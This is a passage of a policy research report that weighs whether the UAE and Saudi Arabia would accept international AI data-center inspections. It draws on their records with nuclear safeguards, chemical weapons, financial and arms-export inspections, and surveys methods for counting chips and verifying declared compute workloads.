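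The best-known statistical dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used a model that allowed for unobserved reasons for accepting the article. She found that the legal promise itself had little effect and that the article had mainly screened governments, attracting those already inclined to comply.

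In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. They also criticized von Stein's statistical method for its strong assumptions. When they compared governments that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, they again found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate. Neither side denies that selection is a problem, but they disagree about the size of the effect, which changes with the method.

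Nuclear research gives some support to the view that treaties constrain states. In Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024), the political scientist Nicholas Miller notes that many studies have found that the NPT limits the spread of nuclear weapons, even after accounting for what makes countries likely to join. Those studies measure whether states seek nuclear weapons, not how they treat inspectors.

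#### What the dispute implies for the UAE

If selection explains the Emirati record, the UAE signed the Additional Protocol in 2009 because it had to give up little, and its good conduct since then is unsurprising. Whether the record is a guide to AI inspections then depends on what made signing easy. A lasting trait, such as the government's closeness to Washington, should also make it more willing to accept inspectors in data centers. Having no nuclear secrets to protect would not, because data centers hold large amounts of other people's confidential information.

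If treaties do change behavior, the UAE's nuclear agreements gave it a trained regulator, working routines and a reputation to protect. This account is less useful for predicting whether the UAE would accept AI inspections, because no AI inspection agreement exists to have the same effect. It is a stronger argument for offering the UAE such an agreement than for expecting the UAE to accept it.

Moments when inspection was burdensome could help distinguish between these accounts. The UAE's obligations became more demanding once it had four reactors running, and it has kept to them, but there is no public record of the IAEA asking for access that the government would have had strong reasons to refuse. Saudi Arabia kept refusing even though this helped to delay a nuclear agreement with the United States for more than a decade, which shows a strong preference but not the reason for it.

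### Which states adopt the Additional Protocol

Governments were slow to adopt the Additional Protocol, then joined in large numbers, but few have joined since. More than six years after the IAEA approved the model text in May 1997, the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, found the pace disappointing. By March 2011, 135 states had signed and 106 had a protocol in force, according to VERTIC (2011), a London research center on verification. Later counts bear out the title of Hibbs (2012), *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*.

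| Date | States with a protocol in force | Average number added per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 | 38 | 6 |
| March 2011 | 106 | 9 |
| End of 2015 | 127 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 143 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 146 | 2 |

The UAE's protocol took effect in December 2010, early in the life of its nuclear program, but about a hundred other states already had one by then.

The time a state takes to finish the legal steps is a poor measure of its enthusiasm. Based on the dates in an older IAEA status list, Uzbekistan took three months to go from Board approval of its protocol to entry into force, the UAE 21 months and Vietnam five and a half years. The United States, the protocol's chief promoter, took more than ten years.

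Domestic politics probably explains much of that variation. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) examined a database of 128 arms control agreements to see why some states sign but never ratify. They found no statistically significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that had failed to ratify it. If anything, that share was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification.

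This does not mean governments are indifferent to inspectors. A count of mechanisms is a poor measure of how intrusive each one is, and the analysis came from the same two-day event as the scores above. Another problem, identified by Downs and his coauthors, is that negotiators design an agreement for the states they expect to join, so the most unwelcome inspections may never reach the text. In Saudi Arabia, where no legislature can block the king, a delay of many years is more likely to be deliberate than in the United States.

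#### The role of the United States

The most detailed comparison of governments' decisions is *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*, a chapter of Gibbons's book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), which follows American efforts to persuade Japan, Indonesia and Egypt to adopt the protocol. Across the book, Gibbons sorts states by how "embedded" they are in the American-led order, meaning how far they share its interests and values. She then looks at whether Washington used routine diplomacy, personal appeals by leaders, rewards or threats.

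Her main finding is that closely embedded states join nonproliferation agreements fairly quickly and with little persuasion, while others take more effort to bring in. Japan and Indonesia adopted the protocol and Egypt did not. Hiroshima for Global Peace's survey of national positions, *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023), fits this pattern. It lists 19 states that consider the protocol an integral part of IAEA safeguards, mostly the United States and its treaty allies, but also the UAE, Indonesia and Mexico.

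Gibbons describes American coercion as rare, but Miller thinks much of her evidence looks like coercion. For instance, the United States and Canada implied that Japan's nuclear supplies would be at risk if it did not ratify the NPT. Michal Onderco, another reviewer in Craig and colleagues, observes that her book relies mainly on American archives and often lacks the perspective of the countries being persuaded. That makes it hard to tell whether a country agreed willingly or gave in to pressure.

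The same ambiguity affects the UAE. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that only states that had signed the protocol should be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programs (Hirsch 2004). Supplier governments never adopted a rule that broad. But when the UAE began planning its reactors in 2008, it knew what the American government wanted from buyers.

Saudi Arabia fits the theory less well. It has been an American security partner for decades but refused the protocol through several administrations. Egypt, a major recipient of American military aid, has also refused it, so good relations with Washington are evidently not enough to make a government accept the protocol.

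#### Brazil, Argentina and Egypt

Brazil objects to the NPT as an unequal bargain. Its 2008 National Defense Strategy says the country will not accept additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also has technology to protect. It enriches uranium and is developing a submarine reactor, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of its centrifuges inspectors could see. Both motives give Brazil a reason to resist intrusive inspection, so outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more.

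Argentina has been less hostile to the protocol but reluctant to move without Brazil. Since 1991 the two countries have inspected each other's nuclear material through a joint agency, alongside IAEA inspectors. Both governments accept foreign inspectors at sensitive plants but decline the protocol. Their choice depends on who is inspecting and whether the duties are mutual.

Egypt has refused the Additional Protocol, and its governments have long said that they will not take on more duties while Israel, which has an undeclared nuclear arsenal, stays outside the NPT. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, a review of Gibbons's book, notes that Egypt's demand for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction remains unresolved. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) also records the argument that comprehensive safeguards are enough.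 Refusal has not kept Egypt from getting reactors, because Russia is building four for it without requiring the protocol.

Brazil's complaint would apply directly to AI inspections if the leading AI powers exempted their own data centers. Egypt's complaint concerns one neighbor's nuclear weapons, so it would apply only if an AI agreement left out a regional rival. Saudi Arabia made a similar demand for equal treatment in 2005.

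### From one field of inspection to another

No published study appears to test whether governments that accept inspectors in one field are more likely to accept them in another. The databases described above are designed for comparing agreements with one another. A proper test would follow the same governments across nuclear, chemical and other inspections to see whether one decision predicts the next, after controlling for alliances and the burden of each inspection.

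Even within the nuclear field, governments that accept one commitment do not reliably accept another. Almost every state belongs to the NPT, but about a quarter of states with safeguards agreements lack the Additional Protocol.

Accepting the protocol is also less informative than refusing it, because most states have accepted it. As the previous section noted, 55 of the 65 states with nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons have done so. Suppose that half of the 65 would admit AI inspectors, and that 95% of the willing states and 75% of the unwilling ones have the protocol. These figures are invented, but they match the overall rate of about 85%. Knowing that a state has the protocol would then raise the chance that it is willing from 50% to 56%, while knowing that it lacks the protocol would lower the chance to 17%.

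That calculation assumes a link between the two fields, which no one has measured. If there is no link, both figures stay at 50%.

### Two countries and several possible causes

When the UAE accepted the protocol, it needed foreign reactors, had close ties with the United States and faced a hostile Iran. Any of these factors, alone or together, could have persuaded it. Saudi Arabia also had close ties with the United States, faced the same threat from Iran and later wanted foreign reactors, but it also wanted to enrich uranium.

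Two countries are too few to separate that many causes. Three causes, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, and two countries show at most two of the eight. Any difference between the UAE and Saudi Arabia, including their size, rulers and uranium deposits, could also explain why one accepted intrusive inspection and the other refused.

Other countries' records rule out the simplest explanations. Japan enriches uranium and accepted the protocol, so wanting to enrich does not always lead to refusal. Egypt imports its reactors and refuses the protocol, so dependence on suppliers is not enough for acceptance. Indonesia accepted it without being an American ally, so an alliance is not necessary. But these are also single cases, each with its own history.

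Counting the two Gulf decisions as independent observations overstates the evidence, because Saudi negotiators knew what the UAE had conceded in 2009 and the UAE can now seek the terms that Saudi Arabia obtained.

Changes within one country are more useful evidence. Saudi Arabia accepted a narrower form of inspection after Washington dropped its demand for the Additional Protocol, while the Iranian threat and the Saudi interest in reactors remained. But the United States also opened a path to enrichment in the same negotiation, so even in this case two things changed at once.

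## How the two states have treated other foreign inspectors

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have also dealt with foreign inspectors of chemical plants, banks, weapons stores and prisons. If the UAE is generally more open to inspection than Saudi Arabia, the difference should appear in these fields too.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. Saudi Arabia ratified the convention in August 1996, before it took effect, and the UAE ratified it in November 2000.

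Routine inspections are fairly mild. The host gets 48 hours' notice for plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals and 120 hours for most others. The convention caps inspections of these less sensitive plants at three a year plus 5% of the number declared, up to 20 in total. A country with 100 such plants would receive no more than eight inspections a year.

The convention also provides for challenge inspections, which are much more intrusive. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It can use managed access to protect secrets and can hold the team outside the site for several days, but it cannot refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it.

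On paper, Saudi Arabia has accepted inspections that could reach a palace or a religious site, the kind of access it reportedly dislikes in the Additional Protocol. That weakens the sovereignty explanation for its nuclear refusal, though perhaps not by much. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, whereas the IAEA uses complementary access every year, so Saudi leaders may regard the convention's duty as theoretical.

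Both countries also had a commercial reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. They have large petrochemical industries, and since April 2000 the convention has barred members from trading some of the listed chemicals with non-members. The UAE ratified seven months after that ban began. The timing suggests a commercial motive but does not prove one. Egypt, which also refuses the Additional Protocol, has stayed out of the convention despite the ban.

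### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. Once the treaty is in force, inspectors can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for signs of a test. The UAE signed in 1996 and ratified in 2000, while Saudi Arabia had not signed as of 2025.

The UAE gave up very little by joining, although the contrast between the two states resembles the one in their nuclear safeguards records. Nobody can carry out an inspection until the treaty takes effect, and the monitoring network has no stations on Emirati territory. The network's plan includes seismic stations in Saudi Arabia, so joining would have had more practical consequences for the Saudi government.

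Joining brought neither government any technology. The Emirati decision is therefore some evidence that the UAE wants to belong to nonproliferation agreements even when it is offered nothing in return, but it is weak evidence of how the country would treat inspectors once they arrived.

### Money-laundering evaluations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It organizes evaluations by experts from other governments, who typically spend two or three weeks in a country interviewing officials, prosecutors and banks. The experts cannot search offices or open bank files on their own authority. But the country has to show them that its system works, so a government that withholds evidence can expect a lower rating.

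Evaluators from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) visited Saudi Arabia in November 2017, and in June 2019 it became the first Arab country with full FATF membership. The UAE's evaluation went worse. Evaluators visited in July 2019 and, in a report published in April 2020, criticized the small number of money-laundering prosecutions, particularly in Dubai. In March 2022 the FATF put the UAE on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

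Banks and investors pay attention to the grey list, although it carries no formal sanctions. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This was a serious threat to a country that promotes itself as a financial center.

The UAE agreed to an action plan, reported on its progress and admitted another FATF team to check the reforms on site. It left the list in February 2024, after almost two years. But that April, the European Parliament objected to taking the UAE off the EU's own list of high-risk countries, and the EU did not remove it until 2025.

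Both governments accepted foreign evaluators, and had little choice if they wanted good standing with the world's banks. The UAE's experience is more informative because the UAE kept cooperating after an embarrassing report. The evaluators assess a country's institutions and mostly do not examine individual customers' confidential information.

### American checks on exported arms

American end-use checks on exported weapons are closer to counting chips in a data center. US law requires the government to monitor how foreign buyers guard and use American weapons. The Defense Department runs Golden Sentry for sales between governments, and the State Department runs Blue Lantern for commercial sales. For the most sensitive items, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, American officials visit the storage site, compare serial numbers with their records, and check the locks, fences and guards.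 Buyers agree to these visits as a condition of sale.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both bought American arms on these terms for decades. It is harder to establish how well they have complied, partly because of gaps in American monitoring and record-keeping. In a 2011 report on the Persian Gulf, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Defense Department officials did not always document their checks on how buyers secured sensitive equipment. It also found that the State Department monitored some night-vision devices less strictly than the Defense Department monitored the same kind.

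The GAO examined the subject again in 2022, after years of war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE led a military coalition. It found at least $54.6 billion in American military support to the two countries from fiscal year 2015 through 2021. The Defense Department had not reported any possible unauthorized use of American equipment, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any, despite reports that coalition airstrikes had killed civilians.

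American officials can confirm that a missile is still in its depot more easily than they can find out where a buyer dropped a bomb. They have often relied on the buyer's word about how weapons are used. In December 2024 the Biden administration promised Congress an assessment of the UAE's assurance that it was not arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war (Zengerle 2024, *Biden to report to US Congress on UAE assurance*). The UAE denied supplying the group. In January 2025 Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs said the administration's briefing had contradicted the denial.

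The two states have long accepted serial-number checks, which is reasonable evidence that they would let Americans count imported hardware, but not that they would let anyone supervise how they use it.

### The UAE's suspension of the F-35 talks

The UAE refused American conditions most openly in a dispute over the F-35 stealth fighter. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, it completed letters of agreement for an arms package worth about $23 billion. *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021) lists up to 50 F-35As for $10.4 billion, 18 MQ-9B drones for $2.97 billion and $10 billion of munitions. Observers saw the package as a reward for the UAE's recognition of Israel the year before.

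President Biden paused the sale of F-35s to the UAE when he took office, then let it go ahead with added conditions. Talks slowed, and in November 2021 an American official said that Washington still intended to sell the jets but needed a clear understanding of "Emirati obligations", according to The Algemeiner's *US Intends to Move Forward on F-35 Sale to UAE* (2021).

On December 14 the UAE suspended talks with the United States on the F-35 sale. An unnamed Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis. The official added that the United States remained the UAE's preferred supplier and that talks might reopen. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby replied that the end-user requirements were "universal, non-negotiable and not specific to the UAE", according to The National's *UAE suspends discussions with US on F-35 sale over sovereignty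 concerns* (2021).

In its own statement, the Emirati embassy in Washington cited "technological advances, evolving regional dynamics, and new priorities", as Bloomberg's *UAE says it's suspending F-35 talks with the US* (2021) reported. The embassy did not mention sovereignty.

#### What the UAE objected to

Neither government published the disputed conditions, and accounts of them differ. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE objected to safeguards against Chinese espionage. The UAE's phone networks used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and earlier in 2021 the United States had pressed the UAE to stop Chinese construction of a suspected military facility. A person familiar with the deal told The National that the problem was sovereignty, not China.

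These accounts may describe the same demands. The Pentagon would see a requirement to remove Chinese equipment from the UAE's networks as a security measure, while Abu Dhabi would see it as a limit on its sovereignty.

The phrase "operational restrictions" also suggests limits on where the UAE could fly the jets. TWZ's *UAE F-35 stealth fighter deal hangs by a thread*, drawing on the Journal's report, says the conditions probably included a promise not to use the jets in Libya or Yemen. US law already limits buyers' use of American weapons to purposes such as internal security and legitimate self-defense. The Washington Institute considered those limits "particularly thorny" for the UAE because the country had recently intervened in Yemen, Libya and Somalia.

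None of these accounts mentions an objection to inspectors' visits, though the unpublished conditions may have included such visits. The reported dispute was over American control of Emirati military operations and foreign relations. *Three Broken Teacups*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, likewise links the suspension to growing scrutiny, restrictions on buying and using American systems, and pressure to reduce ties with China.

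#### Whether the UAE was bargaining

The suspension may have begun as a negotiating move. A fairly junior official wrote the letter announcing it, and an Emirati delegation was due at the Pentagon the same week. Days earlier, the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France for 14 billion euros. AFP took the order as a sign that the UAE had alternatives (*UAE protests 'onerous' Biden conditions for jet-fighters*, 2021). The Soufan Center (2021), an American security research group, interpreted it as an effort to make Washington drop its remaining conditions.

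If the UAE was bluffing when it suspended the F-35 talks in 2021, it kept up the bluff for years. In September 2024, after a report that it would reopen the talks if Trump won the presidential election, a senior Emirati official said it had no plans to do so, whoever won. He repeated the 2021 reasons almost word for word, according to Reuters' *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US* (2024).

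Refusal was also manageable for the UAE, which had expected its first F-35s only in 2027, was already upgrading its F-16s and had the Rafales on order. It had no comparable substitute when it wanted reactors in 2009.

#### Where the sale stands

Trump's return to office did not revive the UAE's F-35 purchase. *US F-35 jets to be sold to Saudi Arabia* (Stone, November 2025) reported that the deal remained stalled over delivery schedules, the aircraft's capabilities and possible Chinese access to its technology. *Saudi F-35 Gambit* (Kasapoglu) says Washington shut the UAE out because of Huawei, and mentions reports that the UAE was interested in China's J-20 stealth fighter. Israel was still the only Middle Eastern country with F-35s in September 2026.

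The UAE opened its whole territory to the IAEA, but it gave up one of the world's most advanced aircraft because it disliked the terms. This is the strongest evidence against treating the country as generally tolerant of foreign oversight.

### The Saudi F-35 purchase

Trump announced in November 2025 that he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia. American officials said the Saudi jets would be less capable than Israel's, in line with a US law that protects Israel's military advantage. According to Stone, they would lack some of Israel's weapons systems and electronic warfare equipment, and Saudi Arabia was unlikely to receive the newest air-to-air missile. It would get two squadrons, several years later. But Trump said the Saudi and Israeli aircraft would be "pretty similar", according to Jewish Insider's *Trump indicated Saudi Arabia may receive F-35s of a similar caliber* (2025).

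Those terms concern what the aircraft can do, but less is known about what Saudi Arabia would have to let Americans check. Army Recognition's *Pentagon fears China could exploit Saudi F-35 deal* says officials who worked on the Emirati case expected Washington to demand physical separation from Chinese equipment and "intrusive end-use monitoring", and perhaps to limit where the jets could be based. It also says conditions are likely to cover the Chinese presence in Saudi telecommunications and data centers as well as air bases.

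The concern about China is at least as serious as it was in the Emirati case. Representatives Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross (2025) warned the secretaries of state and defense that the F-35 sale could severely damage US security if Riyadh shared the technology with Beijing. In a later report, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency questioned whether American and Saudi forces could secure the F-35 sites, since Chinese military personnel had access to Saudi bases.

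The State Department nevertheless approved the sale of 48 aircraft for an estimated $24.3 billion on September 17, 2026, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the department notified Congress the same day, but Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) said the notification was still to come. If i24NEWS is right, the 30-day review ended in mid-October, while the House was in recess.

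The Saudi embassy welcomed the approval and raised no public objection to the conditions. This does not show that Saudi Arabia is more tolerant than the UAE, which also welcomed its own sale and signed the letters of agreement, then balked eleven months later as Washington spelled out the UAE's obligations. Saudi Arabia will face a comparable decision when it has to choose between Chinese equipment and American aircraft.

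### UN human rights investigators

Both governments have limited access for human rights investigators, who had no technology to offer them. Saudi Arabia joined the UN Convention against Torture in 1997 and the UAE in 2012, but both opted out of the article that lets the convention's committee open its own inquiries into systematic torture. Neither has joined the optional protocol, which allows a UN team to visit any place of detention.

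Each government has sometimes invited individual UN experts. Gabriela Knaul, the special rapporteur on judicial independence, visited the UAE in 2014, and Ben Emmerson, the rapporteur on counterterrorism, visited Saudi Arabia in 2017. Both said afterward that their hosts had not let them meet some prisoners they had asked to see. The host sets the date of such a visit and can keep the expert away from particular people, so these visits differ greatly from IAEA inspections at 24 hours' notice.

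Access was worse when investigators might have incriminated senior officials. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in October 2018, Turkish police had to wait 13 days to enter the building. Agnès Callamard, the UN rapporteur who investigated the murder, asked to visit Saudi Arabia and received no reply.

In 2018, a UN expert group reported that members of the two states' coalition in Yemen might have committed war crimes. The Yemeni government, which the coalition supported, then stopped cooperating with the experts, who could not return to the country. Saudi Arabia lobbied against extending the group's mandate, and in October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council rejected an extension by 21 votes to 18.

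These refusals fit the idea that the two states admit inspectors only in return for something. But the investigators also threatened the rulers themselves, as inspectors in Iraq threatened Saddam Hussein, so it is unclear from these cases whether the states refused because they were offered nothing in return or because access was unusually risky for their rulers.

### The state, the prize or the inspector

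| Field | What was at stake | What the state would give up | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Trade in some chemicals | Access to plants; in theory, to any site | Accepted in 2000 | Accepted in 1996 |
| Nuclear test ban | Mainly reputation | Little until the treaty takes effect | Accepted | Had not signed by 2025 |
| Financial crime | Standing with banks and investors | Privacy about weak enforcement | Accepted, including a follow-up visit | Accepted |
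| Ordinary arms sales | American weapons | Access to some weapons stores | Accepted | Accepted |
| F-35 | The most advanced exported fighter | Reportedly, some freedom over military operations and ties with China | Suspended talks | Welcomed the sale; full conditions not public |
| Human rights | No technology or market access | Secrecy about prisons and conduct in war | Mostly refused | Mostly refused |

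Which state was involved explains little of this pattern. Outside nuclear safeguards, the UAE was clearly more willing than Saudi Arabia only on the test ban, where it had to give up almost nothing. Saudi Arabia joined the chemical convention first and had less difficulty with the FATF.

The type of inspector explains somewhat more, since both governments deal more easily with technical bodies than with human rights investigators. But each has also treated inspectors of much the same kind differently. Saudi Arabia accepted the OPCW's right to go anywhere while refusing similar access to the IAEA, and the UAE accepted American officials in its weapons stores while rejecting American terms for the F-35.

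What these governments stood to gain best explains why they accepted inspection when they did. They were offered reactors, trade, investment or weapons, and in most cases would have had trouble getting the same thing elsewhere if they had refused. Gain alone doesn't explain the F-35 case, in which the UAE withdrew from the talks even though it stood to gain a lot. It could buy French jets instead, and the conditions covered its wars and its relations with China as well as the aircraft.

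These cases suggest that either government would probably accept a visit to count imported AI chips if it could not get equally good chips without one, but would resist inspectors who could tell it what to run on the chips or which Chinese companies to work with. A prediction made in advance is more useful than an explanation after the fact, because weighing what a government gains against what it gives up can be made to fit almost any past decision.

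## What inspectors would need to see in an AI data center

An inspector could count the chips in a data center without learning what they were computing. Published proposals for compute inspection cover both counting chips and checking what they compute, and most also cover ways to find undeclared data centers. A government might accept inspectors for one of these tasks and refuse them for another.

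Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, drew up an early list of what inspectors would do. They had in mind an agreement that limits the size of data centers or of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. On site, inspectors would:

- compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory
- check that the chips are of approved types and that their total computing power is within the limit
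- read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs
- look for tampering and check the site's security measures

For the counting, Wasil and colleagues point to New START, a US-Russian treaty that provided for 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles. The researchers think that detecting forbidden training would probably also require chips that keep activity logs. An agreement could station inspectors permanently at some sites, or allow challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

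*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework that the IAEA uses. Under the adapted version, inspectors must confirm that the declared computing took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no large data center is missing from the declaration. A government could cheat by defeating only the weakest of these checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check would detect the cheating.

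### Counting and identifying chips

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is "currently deployable", but visits are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes such a visit step by step. It deals mainly with enforcing US export controls, but suggests that the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

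Before the visit, the company sends its export license, a list of serial numbers, shipping records, and a facility layout or a map of the server racks. It also names the employees who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, compare the company's equipment database with what is in the racks, and take photographs tagged with the time and place. They then report any discrepancies.

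In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One of these tools is an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a site. Her AI equivalent is a confidential report on all the hardware in a data center, including chips, servers, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such a report.

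Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium. Each has a serial number, so a count should be exact, whereas nuclear accounts have to allow for measurement error. But the inventory changes as chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a campus with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so a list that was accurate at first but never updated would soon have hundreds of wrong entries.

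Chips are also easier to fake than nuclear material. An inspector can measure whether a fuel rod contains uranium, but a non-working server with the right sticker may look genuine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's description of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

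Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and that its labels haven't been tampered with. A stronger test is to power on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key, though this takes longer.

Some checks would not require a visit. An auditor could direct an employee with a camera around the building over a live video link, although AI-generated video might fool the auditor. The US government could also pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Shipping chips might suit a government that objects mainly to having inspectors on its territory. This check would need a central register of who owns which chips, and other governments would have to cooperate for the register to cover chips resold abroad.

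The comparison with nuclear fuel is weakest on diversion. A state that diverts uranium has to move it, and inspectors can notice that it is missing. But a data center's owner can let a banned customer use the chips over the internet without moving them, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the diversion. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, but this would be more intrusive than counting chips.

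#### An example with 299 chips

Suppose a campus declares 100,000 chips and 1% of the entries in its inventory are false, because the owner has moved those chips elsewhere. An inspector who picks one entry at random has a 99% chance of picking a true one. The chance of picking only true entries in *n* checks is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

*chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − 0.99^n*

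It takes 299 checks to bring the chance just over 95%. The size of the campus hardly matters, and the same number would work equally well for a million chips.

The share of false entries matters much more. If the owner has moved only 100 of the 100,000 chips, or 0.1%, 299 checks would find a false entry about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. They would also need more checks if they couldn't recognize every fake. If 1% of entries were false and half the fakes were good enough to pass, the number would rise from 299 to 598.

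These checks start from the owner's list, so they can reveal entries that match no real chip but not chips the owner left off. To find unlisted chips, inspectors would have to choose racks at random and look up each chip on the list, which requires access to the whole hall.

Even if all 299 chips were genuine and in the right place, they could be training a model that the agreement forbids. Also, if the same owner kept 20,000 undeclared chips in another city, inspectors could check all 100,000 declared chips and find nothing wrong.

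### Checking what the chips compute

Uranium enrichment leaves particles behind, but computation leaves no similar residue on a chip. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country and delete from the original machines. Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the computation is running or rely on records that the operator could not have altered.

The electricity a chip draws contains clues about the work it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores using these clues to check declared workloads, with measurements from an Nvidia H200, a data center chip. A dataset it cites contains recordings of AI training hidden inside work declared as serving (answering users' requests), a kind of deception that inspectors would have to detect.

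Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check declared work:

- Sensors measure how much power the chips use, and analysts estimate how much computing this represents. If the declared jobs account for much less, the chips have probably been doing something else.
- The operator hands over intermediate results from a training run. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments on chips they trust, to see whether they get roughly the same answers.
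- Devices on the network record samples of the data that chips exchange, which should fit the declared job.
- Security features in the chips produce signed certificates of the code and data behind each result.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world instead of monitoring individual chips. Inspectors would still have to analyze the recordings to learn how the operator used the computers.

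These methods are closer to the seals and cameras the IAEA leaves in place between visits than to environmental sampling. The host has to accept foreign equipment in the building all year and trust that it doesn't spy on or sabotage the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of the devices.

The measurements are also imprecise. Suppose that power readings on a campus of 100,000 chips have a 5% margin of error, a figure invented for illustration. An operator could then hide work equal to the full-time use of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale computing, so the hidden work could count as large-scale too.

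Until researchers make substantial progress, a cheat could probably get around both the sensors and the chips' security features. Interviews with staff and whistleblower programs need less preparation, but they depend on employees feeling safe enough to speak. That is doubtful in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have both kept UN experts from meeting prisoners.

Some proposals go beyond observation. The draft treaty in Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would use inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and controls on the chips. If these measures could not give enough assurance about how an owner was using the chips, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The UAE would probably dislike this requirement even more than a chip count, since it reportedly gave up the F-35 over limits on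 how it could use the jets.

### Secrets inside the building

Counting chips exposes fairly little to inspectors, who learn serial numbers, the layout of the racks and perhaps the scale of the operation. Checking workloads can expose much more. The declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would include a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), code, training data and records of use. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model without having paid to train it.

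Managed access works in nuclear plants because the evidence inspectors need, such as a surface sample, is often separate from what the operator wants to keep secret. In a data center, the same file may be both. Someone would have to test the model to check that it complies with a limit on what it can do, and examine the training data to check that it contains nothing the agreement bans.

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out forbidden training without letting them see exactly what the chips are doing. Automated tests might make this possible. Baker and colleagues describe running them on small clusters of computers that both sides guard. The inspectorate provides the chips and protects them from tampering, while the operator supervises the inspectors and controls what leaves the room. The operator loads a model, a program tests it, and only a brief result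 such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

Some existing chips offer a related feature called Confidential Computing, which runs an approved program on encrypted data and is meant to keep the data hidden from everyone else. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. But it is not yet secure enough for an operator to rely on against a capable government. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this and related security features.

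Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a compromise in which inspectors see the code for a short time. They measure the chips' power use and network traffic while a known job runs, then use those measurements to train software that recognizes similar jobs elsewhere. Inspectors would still learn secrets during the visit, though these might be out of date within months or a couple of years. That may reassure an AI developer, but it would not help a hospital or bank whose customers' records remain sensitive for decades.

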